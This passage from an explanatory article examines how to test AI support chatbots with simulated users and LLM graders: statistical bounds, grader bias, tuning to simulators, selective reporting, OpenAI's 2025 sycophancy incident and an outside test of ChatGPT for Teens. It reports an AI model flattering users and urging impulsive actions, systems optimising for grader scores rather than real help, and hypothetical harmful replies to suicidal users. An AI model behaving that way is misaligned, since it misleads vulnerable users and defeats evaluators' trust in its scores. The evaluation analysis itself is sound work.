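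These findings are compatible if graders favor familiar writing or reasoning more than they favor their own work as such. That would still be a problem for the stress-support developer, because if the chatbot's model treats a breathing exercise as an adequate answer to suicidal thoughts, a grader that uses the same model may accept it too. A grader from another company is better, though it can make its own errors.

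### No failures in 500 sessions

Even a perfect grader would leave uncertainty about how often the chatbot fails. Suppose a share *p* of sessions contains a harmful reply. If sessions are independent, the probability of finding none in *n* sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

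p ≈ 3/n.

If a chatbot completes n independent sessions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. With 500 sessions, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. A chatbot that fails more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 500 sessions without a failure.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a test that finds no harmful replies is good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. If one session in 1,000 contained a harmful reply, there would be about a 61% chance that 500 independent sessions contained none. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 sessions.

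For the same reason, OpenAI's replays can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs at that rate, a replay of 100,000 messages has only about a 39% chance of containing one. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure is rarer than that would take 600,000 messages without one.

The bound also covers only failures that the grader can detect. If the grader catches 80% of harmful sessions, the bound rises from 0.6% to 0.6/0.8, or 0.75%. If it never notices when the chatbot fails to ask about suicidal thoughts, the test puts no bound on how often this happens. Kaur recommends measuring how often the test detects a fault by running it on a *positive control*, a system known to have that fault. The developer could use a deliberately unsafe version of the chatbot.

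### Fifty sessions with one profile

The stress-support sessions are not independent. All 50 sessions with the nurse involve the same person with the same problem, so a chatbot that handles one safely will probably handle the others safely too.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variation in results that lies between profiles. If ρ is 0, sessions with the same profile are no more alike than any others. If it is 1, all 50 sessions with a profile have the same result, and the developer has only ten separate observations. With *m* sessions per profile, the *design effect* is

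1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The design effect measures how much the similarity between sessions with the same profile increases the variance of an average, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. With 50 sessions per profile and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3, or 15.7. A test of 500 sessions is then worth about 500/15.7, or 32 independent sessions. If no session fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 9% rather than 0.6%.

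If a test has no failures, the developer has to assume a value for the correlation, because the results have no variation from which to estimate it. A value of 0.3 is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, measured a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers provided about as much information as 407 independent ones.

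Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent trials is only a rough shortcut. A *beta-binomial* model is more appropriate because it gives each profile its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With the same correlation, the bound under this model is about 4%, which is lower than 9% but still more than six times the 0.6% for independent sessions.

The table shows the bounds for other ways of dividing up the sessions, assuming no failures and a correlation of 0.3.

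| Profiles | Sessions per profile | Total sessions | Effective sample | Bound, shortcut | Bound, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 32 | 9.0% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 33 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 135 | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

With *k* profiles, the effective sample cannot exceed k/ρ, however many sessions the developer runs. For ten profiles and ρ = 0.3, that limit is about 33. Extra sessions help somewhat more under the beta-binomial model because they can reveal rare failures within a profile. Even so, the bound is lower with 50 profiles of ten sessions each than with ten profiles of 500 each, and the developer runs only a tenth as many sessions.

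The new profiles have to differ in ways that matter, since forty variations on the tired nurse would add little. If no profile describes someone who hints at suicidal thoughts, running more sessions won't show how the chatbot responds to such hints.

The sampling error of ±3.5 points given earlier for the developer's main result, the 20% of distressed closing messages, assumed that sessions were independent. Similarity within profiles gives a design effect of 15.7, which raises the error to about ±14 points. When results vary, a developer can estimate the dependence from the data with *clustered standard errors*, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for related questions. But these tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of at least about 50 clusters, and the developer has only ten profiles.

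### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Several sessions with the same profile still help measure consistency. Suppose two chatbots each ask about suicidal thoughts in 80% of the sessions where they should. Chatbot A asks in 80% of sessions with each of ten profiles, while Chatbot B always asks with eight of them and never with the other two. The table shows the share of profiles with which each chatbot would succeed.

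| | In a single session | At least once in ten | Every time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 80% | almost 100% | 11% |
| Chatbot B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

For a profile with success rate *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* sessions is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. Researchers call the averages of these probabilities over all tasks *pass@k* and *pass^k*. Chatbots A and B both have an overall success rate of 80%, but A is unreliable with everyone, while B has a specific fault with two kinds of user.

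The two measures differ widely for real agents. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks, but in all 20 runs on only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of success in all 20 runs, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for success in a single run but second for success in all 20.

Success in at least one run is a sensible measure when someone can discard the failures, as a programmer can when automatic tests identify the working version. A person in distress can't choose among ten replies, so the rate of success in every run is more relevant to a support chatbot. Yet many papers report only the single-run success rate, often estimated from one run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

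### Correcting the grader with a small human sample

Instead of assuming that a grader is accurate, the developer can measure its error on a few sessions and subtract it. This is the idea behind *prediction-powered inference*. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the basic estimator for a pass-or-fail grader:

corrected rate = grader's pass rate − (grader's pass rate on the human-labelled sample − people's pass rate on that sample).

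Suppose the grader passes 90% of the 500 sessions as supportive. The developer generates 50 more from the same profiles and has both clinicians and the grader score them. The grader passes 45 of the 50 (90%) and the clinicians pass 39 (78%), so the grader's pass rate is 12 percentage points too high. Subtracting those 12 points from the grader's rate for the 500 sessions gives a corrected rate of 78%.

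An interval has to include the uncertainty from both samples. If *f* is the grader's pass rate on *n* sessions and *s*² is the variance of the grader's errors on *m* labelled ones, the standard error is

SE = √[f(1 − f)/n + s²/m].

Assume that all six disagreements were sessions that the grader passed and the clinicians failed. The error is then 1 in 12% of cases and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106. This gives

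SE = √[0.09/500 + 0.106/50] ≈ 0.048.

The 95% interval is 78% ± 1.96 × 4.8 points, or roughly 69% to 87%. It would be wider if it accounted for the similarity between sessions that share one of the ten profiles.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 50 labelled sessions. Grading another 5,000 sessions would hardly narrow the interval, but if clinicians labelled 200 sessions instead of 50, it would narrow to about ±5 points. The clinicians' labels alone would give 78% ± 11 points, so the 500 graded sessions add only a little precision here. They would add more if the grader made fewer errors.

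The correction depends on labeling a random sample of sessions. If the developer picks sessions that look doubtful, the grader's error on them won't represent its error on the rest. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, sets a minimum of 15 human labels and warns against running significance tests on uncorrected scores, even when a grader agrees closely with people. Suppose two versions are equally good, but the grader passes one 3 percentage points more often because its replies are longer. With enough sessions, the difference will test as significant, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the grader's preference for length.

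A correction measured on one version may also be wrong for the next. Suppose the grader passes 88% of version B's sessions and overrates them by only 4 points, so the true rate is 84%. Subtracting the 12 points measured on version A would give 76%, and B would look worse than A when it is better. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with real models when one set of human labels was used to correct both models' scores. The developer therefore needs new human labels for each version.

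Prediction-powered inference corrects for the grader's errors but not the simulated user's. The corrected figure of 78% estimates the share of simulated sessions that clinicians would pass. In Bentley and colleagues' study, for example, the graders agreed well with clinicians, but the clinicians' ratings of how openly the simulated users disclosed their distress matched the profiles only 36.5% of the time. To estimate the pass rate with real people, the developer would need clinicians to grade sessions with real people.

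## Why a developer's own tests support fewer conclusions

Suppose the stress-support developer adds more profiles, switches to a grader from another company and has clinicians label a random sample of sessions. The results would be more accurate, but one person would still have chosen the users, changed the chatbot in response to the results and decided what to report. The argument that this matters has five premises:

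1. The test situations come from the builder's own idea of users.
2. The builder adjusted the system until it passed the test.
3. The simulated user, the chatbot and the grader share a model or a definition of success, so their errors agree.
4. The tester decides when to stop, what counts and what to publish.
5. Nobody else can check.

None of these requires dishonesty. Each weakens a different conclusion, and a developer can fix one while leaving the others in place.

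### The builder's own idea of users

When a developer overlooks a kind of user, neither the chatbot nor the test covers that user. For example, the stress-support developer might not think of people who write about someone else, such as a husband worried about his wife. The chatbot would then have no instructions for such users, and none of the ten profiles would describe one. The test wouldn't reveal the problem, even with 5,000 sessions instead of 500.

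Software engineers have an old rule that programmers shouldn't be the only testers of their own programs, partly because a programmer who misreads the specification will write a test with the same misreading, and the program will pass. Programmers often test small parts of their own code, and this works well when they know the correct output in advance, but nobody has a specification of what stressed people will write.

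For *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) built six simulated users for a restaurant service and trained one booking system with each. Three of the simulated users followed hand-written rules, including one for asking whether there was anything else on offer. The other three learned from recorded dialogues and asked this less often. When 100 people tried each system, the systems trained with rule-based users solved 81–91% of their problems, and the others 61–82%. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the simulated users asked this question. A simulated user trained on recorded dialogues can therefore reproduce the common paths through a conversation and neglect the rest.

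The developer also chooses which model plays the user, and that choice can change the results. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench and changed only the customer. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users, but its success rate rose to 82.4–84.4% when leading commercial models played the customer. With two small models that had no special training for the role, the rate was about 15 points lower than with real users. With simulators that researchers had trained for the role, it differed from the real-user rate by at most 10.3 points.

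This premise undermines the claim that the ten profiles resemble the chatbot's future users, and therefore any rate calculated from them. It is a weaker reason to distrust the faults that the test finds. Developers often know where to look for faults. A developer who knows that the chatbot loses track of early messages in a long session can test for that, while an outsider might never think of it.

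To find kinds of users it hasn't thought of, the developer could ask nurses and students to write profiles without showing them the chatbot's instructions. Records of real users can help too. Phan and colleagues worked from conversations in which people had noted why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They identified 13 recurring behaviours, including judging replies by criteria the user never mentions, changing the requirements a little at a time and not cooperating with clarifying questions. The developer could write a profile for each behaviour.

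### Tuning the system to the simulator

A developer who edits the chatbot after every failed session with simulated users will end up with a chatbot that passes. It may have become better for everyone, or only for those simulated users. Researchers can tell which by tuning a system with one simulator and testing it with another.

*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) describes a flight-booking system that learned how to ask for and confirm travel details. It learned from 100,000 practice dialogues with the simplest kind of simulated caller, a table of probabilities for each user action given the system's last action, P(a_u | a_s). The system then scored 129.9 points with that caller, but 62.9 with a simulated caller that had a consistent goal. The best of four hand-built systems had scored 108.2 with real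 people, so the first score alone would have made the new system look like an improvement.

The simple caller was also useless for comparing systems, because systems trained with better simulated callers scored about the same with it as the system trained only with the simple caller.

Later experiments found similar drops, including one in *GenTUS* (2022), which introduced a simulated user based on a language model. The newest is in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). The table shows one system from each study.

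| Study | Measure | With the simulator used for tuning | With another simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schatzmann and colleagues | Points for details filled in and confirmed | 129.9 | 62.9 |
| Shi and colleagues | Success rate | 99.0% | 30.5% |
| *GenTUS* | Success rate | 78% | 50% |
| Suh and colleagues | Score from language models, out of 100 | 88.5 | 72.9 |

These are some of the larger drops, and they may be partly due to the second simulator being harder rather than to tuning. The *GenTUS* results show how to separate the two explanations.

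| | Tested with the rule-based simulator | Tested with GenTUS |
|---|---|---|
| System tuned to the rule-based simulator | 78% | 50% |
| System tuned to GenTUS | 68% | 53% |

Even the system tuned to GenTUS scored 15 points higher with the rule-based simulator than with GenTUS, so the rule-based simulator is easier. The system tuned to the rule-based simulator scored 28 points higher with it than with GenTUS. The 13-point difference between those two gaps is the total the two systems gained from being tested on the simulators they were tuned to.

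A system can also do well with a simulator it was not tuned to. In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018), systems tuned to a simulator trained on real dialogues succeeded 96.6% of the time with that simulator and 94.0% with a rule-based one. Systems tuned to the rule-based simulator succeeded 99.5% of the time with it, but only 45.5% with the simulator trained on real dialogues. A developer who saw only each system's score with its own simulator would have preferred the systems tuned to the rule-based one, even though they did much worse with a different simulator.

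Suh and colleagues also tested their assistants with people. They first trained a small language model in conversations with a larger one that played the user, while two other language models graded the conversations. The small model's average grade with this simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5. Then 283 people compared pairs of assistants side by side for at least five turns while working on pieces of writing. They preferred the trained assistant to the original 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. A second assistant, trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages, scored about the same with the role-playing simulator (88.7), but people preferred it to the first trained assistant 57.3% of the time. Using a bigger model to play the user brought no significant gain.

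*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an agent trained in customer service with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer, set to write with very little randomness. When GPT-4.1 played the customer in tests instead, the agent's score on retail tasks rose until about training step 600 or 700, then fell sharply. With DeepSeek as the customer, the score stayed high throughout, so a developer who tested only with DeepSeek would have seen no reason to stop training. Lenient grading can't explain the difference, because success depended on the final state of a database. Making the simulated customer's messages more random prevented the fall.

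### The best of 20 versions

Most of these systems adjusted themselves over thousands of practice conversations. A developer who edits instructions by hand might try only 20 versions, but that is enough to produce a misleading result even if none of the edits has any effect.

Suppose that with every version, 33% of sessions would end in flagged distress if the developer could run the test forever. The previous section put the error on the developer's 20% at about ±14 points, which corresponds to a standard error σ of 7 points. If each version's score has its own independent, normally distributed error, the best of *n* versions will on average look better than it is by

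σ × E(n),

where E(n) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Versions tried | E(n) | Apparent advantage of the best version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 13 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18 points |

The best of 20 equally good versions would therefore show flagged distress in about 20% of closing messages, the figure the developer reported, instead of 33%.

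If every version faced the same ten profiles, the errors would be less independent, because an unusually easy set would raise every version's score. If half of the variance were shared this way, the advantage would be about 9 points instead of 13. The developer would still be choosing whichever version happened to suit those ten profiles.

Development consists of adjusting a system until it works, and many adjustments are real improvements. A chatbot that now gives a crisis line's number where it used to give none is better, whatever its test score. Picking the version with the best score is also sensible. If the versions' true success rates varied with a standard deviation of 7 points, the top scorer of 20 would be about 9 points better than average. But its score would overstate its true rate by about 9 points, so the developer can't report that score as the chatbot's success rate.

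The developer can avoid this problem by writing extra profiles, setting them aside during development and running the chosen version on them once. In the example with 20 equally good versions, the expected result is then 33%. If the developer dislikes the result, edits the chatbot and runs the same profiles again, those profiles are no longer a fresh test.

A second simulator also helps, and with the toolkit in *ConvLab-3* (2022), adding one takes only a change to a configuration file. Results from Shi and colleagues suggest the benefit can be large. Ranking their six systems by success with the simulator each was tuned to gives almost no agreement with the share of people's problems they solved (Kendall's τ = 0.07). Ranking them by average success across all six simulators gives a τ of 0.73. Six systems are too few to expect the same figures elsewhere.

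Testing with many simulators can't replace testing with people, because the simulators may share faults. Phan and colleagues found that agents trained with their simulator beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 under all nine simulators that neither group had trained with. This is good evidence that the advantage isn't specific to one simulator, but they didn't test whether people would notice it.

### Errors that agree

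In the study by Suh and colleagues, the assistant tuned to a role-playing user also improved with a simulator trained on real people's messages, from 60.9 to 72.9, but people still saw no improvement. One likely reason is that the same language models scored this second test and provided the scores that guided the training. Changing the simulated user but not the grader doesn't rule out that the assistant has learned to produce responses the grader scores highly. On a separate benchmark with three different graders, the tuned assistant beat the original in 55.4% of comparisons. The tasks differed from those in the human study, so the grader may not be the only cause.

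A second check adds much less when it fails on the same cases as the first. Suppose two graders each miss 20% of harmful replies. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 4% of those replies. If they run on the same model with the same rubric, they may miss nearly the same replies, so the share missed by both could stay close to 20%. A grader may also be lenient towards its own model's writing, as described in the previous section.

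The developer can create the same problem with three different models by giving them all the same mistaken definition of success. Suppose the developer believes that support means offering a calming technique. They then tell the chatbot to offer one, write user profiles of people who want one, and give the grader a rubric that checks whether the reply contained one. All three models will treat a breathing exercise as a good response to a woman who wanted to talk about her father's death. Using a grader from another company wouldn't change this, because it would apply the same rubric.

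If the grading model shares mistakes with the model being tested, it might pass bad replies, which undermines the conclusion that the replies were good or harmless. The problem is much smaller where a program can check the result exactly, such as whether a reply contains the right telephone number. Human graders can also share mistakes, especially if they trained together or work from the same rubric.

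The remedy is to have people label a sample of sessions *blind*, without knowing which version wrote the replies or what the grader decided. They should also help define success. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful order of work for grading AI answers about the news. Experts first settle the standards and label examples. The standards then stay fixed, so if the automated grader disagrees with the experts, engineers may change only the grader. A developer who rewrites the rubric every time clinicians disagree with the grader is changing the standards instead.

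Goldfarb and colleagues also argue that companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework". Most of these researchers work for Forum AI, which develops such graders. They tested their own method with experts from their own network, so their argument applies to that test too.

### Deciding when to stop and what to publish

Suppose the chatbot gives a harmful reply in one session in 500, and treat the sessions as independent for simplicity. A test of 500 sessions then has about a 37% chance of finding nothing. If the developer reruns a test that has failed, up to three runs in all, and reports the first clean one, the chance of having a clean result to report is

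1 − (1 − 0.37)³ ≈ 0.75.

The developer may have a legitimate reason for each rerun, such as a small edit that should have fixed the problem. The published claim, "no harmful reply in 500 sessions", would be true in every case.

Decisions about which sessions to count have a similar effect. If a simulated user writes something absurd and the chatbot answers badly, the developer may delete the session as a simulator error. That is reasonable, but nobody looks for absurd messages in sessions that went well, so the deletions remove mostly failures.

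Unfavourable results may also never be published. *Patient Engagement with Conversational Agents in Health Applications 2016–2022* found only 14 randomised trials of health chatbots worldwide. The pattern of their results suggested that trials with poor outcomes might have gone unpublished, though with so few trials this statistical evidence is weak. The review also suggests that developers may be reluctant to share their findings.

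Someone has to make these decisions, and outside testers make them too. Fixed rules could even do harm if they stopped a developer from following up something strange in a transcript, which is often how people discover faults. But a developer can explore freely first and then run a separate test with the rules written down. For the stress-support chatbot, the rules might be:

- 500 sessions, ten each from 50 new profiles, run once.
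- The classifier and grader as they stand today.
- Two people who can't see the chatbot's replies decide which sessions to exclude.
- If the classifier flags distress in more than 30% of closing messages, the developer drops the claim that the chatbot relieves distress.

Registering the rules with a date, in a public registry or with someone outside the project, turns them into a prediction that can fail. For example, the researchers registered the main hypothesis for OpenAI's replay forecasts, so readers know that it failed.

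### Results that nobody else can check

A reader who has only the developer's summary can't detect any of these problems and has no basis for claiming that another tester would have reached the same conclusion. With the transcripts, the reader could apply another grader, look for answer leakage and check whether the fall in distress comes mostly from polite goodbyes.

Keeping data private is normal even in fields with much stricter rules. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding and classed the data as available to others in only five. Drug companies can cite patients' privacy as a reason, but the 500 simulated sessions contain no real person's words, so the stress-support developer has less reason to keep them private.

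A better reason for secrecy is that a published test is easier to cheat. Goldfarb and colleagues publish their standards but withhold their test questions so that companies can't tune their models to the questions. The stress-support developer could avoid most of this conflict between openness and preventing cheating by publishing the transcripts after the test and writing new profiles for the next version. Readers still couldn't tell from one run's transcripts how many other runs there had been, so the developer should publish that number too.

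### Evidence from other fields

Medical researchers have measured whether a study's results differ when its sponsor has a stake in them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers on trials of drugs and medical devices. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other trials, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The conclusions of sponsored trials also matched their results less often.

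The usual quality checks didn't explain the difference. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most checks and reported satisfactory blinding more often. So a well-run test can still favour its sponsor, perhaps through the choice of question. *Negative pressure wound therapy*, a study of missing results in research on a wound treatment, lists several suspected sources of bias, including inappropriate comparisons, selective reporting and restrictions on publication. A developer could likewise compare its chatbot only with a deliberately bad version.

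The pattern doesn't appear in every study. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted 11 earlier studies of surgery; five found an effect of sponsorship and six did not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between funding and conclusions among 67 trials of additives to infant formula. However, the conclusions were positive in 32 of 40 industry trials (80%) and 7 of 11 trials with other funding (64%), and 11 trials are too few to rule out a real difference.

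Psychotherapy research is a closer comparison because the researcher's stake is often belief in a method rather than money. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) analysed 240 trials in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*. They compared trials in which a researcher showed *allegiance* to the therapy, for example by having developed it, with trials in which no researcher did. The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large in the trials with allegiance. When the researcher had developed the therapy and also supervised or trained the therapists, the odds ratio was 2.39 times as large.

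Suppose 30% of patients recover without therapy, and trials by researchers with no allegiance to the therapy find that it doubles the odds of recovery.

| Who ran the trial | Odds ratio | Recovery with therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers without allegiance | 2.00 | 46% |
| Researchers with allegiance | 2.62 | 53% |
| Developers who supervised or trained the therapists | 4.78 | 67% |

The last row most resembles the case of the stress-support developer, who filled every role, but its multiplier is also the least certain. It comes from six groups of trials, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.99. Allegiance had no clear effect in trials of cognitive behavioural therapy, the most studied type, or in trials that checked whether therapists had delivered the treatment as intended. The latter result gives some support to outside checks as a remedy.

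Some researchers think therapies really do work better in studies run by their supporters, because people who believe in a therapy deliver it better. This explanation works less well for a chatbot, since every user gets the same software. But a developer may still get better test results, because a developer is less likely than an outsider to run the chatbot with the wrong settings.

*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* describes allegiance as a human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, and advises against treating it as a deliberate attempt to distort results. One remedy it mentions is a trial in which supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side. Two chatbot developers could similarly each write half of the simulated-user profiles for a test of both chatbots.

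The pattern extends to education. In *School‐Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion*, evaluators who had no part in designing or running a programme found the smallest average effect, 0.055 standard deviations, which wasn't clearly different from zero.

These multipliers don't carry over to chatbot tests. The trials involved real patients or pupils, and nobody assigned sponsors or believers to them at random. Companies may, for instance, choose to fund trials of their most promising products. The figures make it reasonable to expect that a tester's stake can affect results even when the methods look sound, but they don't show how large the effect is with simulated users.

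### Failures count for more than clean results

If the developer publishes a transcript in which the chatbot tells a suicidal student to try a breathing exercise and go to bed, the chatbot can produce that reply, no matter who ran the test. Someone should read the transcript to make sure that the grader hasn't raised a false alarm and that the simulated user's messages made sense. If both are true, the failure is real, but one failure doesn't show how common such replies are.

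A clean result depends on how likely the test was to find a fault. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the chatbot has a particular fault, and *d* the probability that the test would reveal it. After a clean result, the probability of the fault is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If the fault was as likely as not beforehand, this gives:

| Chance that the test would reveal the fault | Chance of the fault after a clean result |
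|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

All of the problems above can lower *d* or leave readers unable to tell what it is. The profiles may all fail to trigger the fault, the grader may pass the harmful reply, or the developer may have rerun the test until it found no fault.

By the same formula, independence isn't enough. Developers can read the chatbot's hidden instructions and internal records, and they know which parts they wrote in a hurry. Most would also much rather find a dangerous fault before their users do. An outsider who chats with the finished product for an afternoon may have a far smaller chance of finding it. The outsider's clean result would then be weaker evidence than the developer's, provided the developer searched hard and reported everything.

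The developer can estimate *d* roughly with the deliberately unsafe chatbot suggested in the previous section. A colleague should choose its faults, because the developer will tend to choose the kinds the test already covers.

### Two developers with identical transcripts

Suppose two developers, Anna and Ben, each publish transcripts of 500 simulated sessions with their own stress-support chatbots. By coincidence, the two sets of transcripts are identical, and neither contains a harmful reply. Anna wrote her profiles and grading rules before she built her chatbot, and ran the test once. Ben built his chatbot first, then tested it, edited it and tested it again, up to 20 times, and published the first clean run.

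Every statement about the 500 sessions themselves is equally true for both chatbots. If a reader found a harmful reply that the grader had missed, it would count equally against both.

Anna's clean result is better evidence than Ben's about what future users will experience. Suppose each chatbot had a 50% chance of having a fault that produces a harmful reply in one session in 500, and suppose Ben's edits didn't affect the fault. If her chatbot had the fault, Anna had a 37% chance of getting a clean result, so her result lowers the probability of the fault from 50% to 27%. Ben was almost certain to get a clean run within 20 attempts, with or without the fault, so his result leaves the probability at about 50%.

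The same transcripts can support different conclusions because Ben may also have up to 19 failed runs that he hasn't published. If he published those too, readers could count the harmful replies and might learn more about his chatbot than about Anna's, because he ran many more sessions. If his first run was clean, his evidence on this point is as good as hers, but readers can't know that unless he tells them.

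Anna's method has a weakness too. Settling the test before she built the chatbot kept her from adjusting the test to suit it, but she knew the profiles while she was building, so she may have written the chatbot's instructions with those ten people in mind. She could have avoided this by asking a colleague to write the profiles and not show them to her until the chatbot was finished. The test would still miss the worried husband if the colleague didn't think of him either.

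## What outside testers have found, and their own limits

Several companies' own test results differ from what other people found in the same products. Sometimes the two sides disagree about the facts, but more often they measured different things.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, that made the model more *sycophantic*. It tried too hard to please, so it flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release:

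- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly gave good results.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares them with the rest, people seemed to like it.
- Safety tests mainly covered harm by malicious users, along with answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide.
- Some expert testers inside the company said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

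None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company weighed the experts' doubts against the good numbers and released the update. After two days of monitoring use and feedback, it saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

The A/B test measured approval, which a flattering reply can earn without helping the user. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by something it had trained the model to get. The ratings came from real users, so testing with people doesn't by itself prevent this problem. The stress-support developer would make the same mistake by asking users only whether they liked the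 chatbot.

This case is a stronger argument for testing for more things than for outside testing. OpenAI's own experts noticed something before the public did, and an outside team running the same automated tests would probably have seen the same good results. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the numbers look good.

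### ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports an outside test with more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after. Common Sense Media is a US advocacy group that reviews technology for families. Its testers were people posing as teenagers, so they were simulated users too.

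For the mental health part, three psychiatrists reviewed 390 prompts in advance and judged that 201 called for a referral to outside help. Testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and checked what each response contained.

| Response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
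| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep them off it, partly because ChatGPT had missed more than a quarter of the warranted referrals. The share it made was 77% before the launch and 74% after. With 201 prompts, the margin of error on that change is about ±8 points if the responses are independent, so the launch may have made no difference to the overall rate. The fall in hotline referrals is slightly larger than its margin of error, but Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, which would also explain a difference.

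The comparison with a fixed standard is more convincing. Both before and after the launch, ChatGPT referred users to some resource in 88% of the responses about suicide and self-harm that called for one, below the 95% that Common Sense Media requires for the most severe harms.

OpenAI disputed several findings. The table shows Common Sense Media's results and OpenAI's replies, most of them reported in *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026).

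| Question | Common Sense Media's result | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does ChatGPT refer teenagers to hotlines? | Less often than before, on the selected prompts | It displayed more hotline resources to under-18s during this period |
| Do parents receive alerts about a crisis? | No alerts from more than a dozen new accounts | Much of the testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking |
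| Does ChatGPT recognise teenagers who register as adults? | Not within seven days | Recognition can take up to two weeks |
| Can parents enforce study time? | No, a teenager can delete the "@study" prefix | The flexibility is intentional |

Both statements about hotlines could be true. OpenAI may be counting how many times ChatGPT showed a hotline, which would rise if more teenagers used it or if it showed hotlines to people who didn't need them. The overall share of responses with a hotline also depends on the mix of topics. That share rose from 4% to 58% on prompts about substance use, but fell from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm and from 63% to 3% on depression. If these three topics were equally common, the overall share would fall from 52% to 46%. If 60% of the conversations were about substance use and 20% about each of the others, it would rise from 33% to 51%. Only OpenAI has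 the logs that would show the real mix.

The dispute over parental alerts is about whether the test accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to work. Testers linked each new account to a parent's account and spent between a few minutes and an hour explicitly discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No alert arrived. When OpenAI reviewed a draft of the report, it told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it later added this to its help pages. Common Sense Media checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but didn't say how many accounts were in each group.

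If only six accounts had been linked for long enough, a system that sent alerts in 39% of such conversations would have about a 5% chance of sending none.

Common Sense Media's own explanation is that alerts depend on weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Its evidence is thin. One of the two alerts it received after the launch came on 28 August, three days into the second round of testing, on an account it says was separate from the one in the first round. The accounts that produced alerts after the launch were also paid, while the new accounts were free. Testers could tell these explanations apart by linking new accounts, waiting a day and then running the same conversations.

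OpenAI's explanation doesn't account for all of the results either. In the first round, testers used one account for weeks and entered 541 prompts that called for crisis resources, but the account produced only two alerts. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure, and the other came three days after it.

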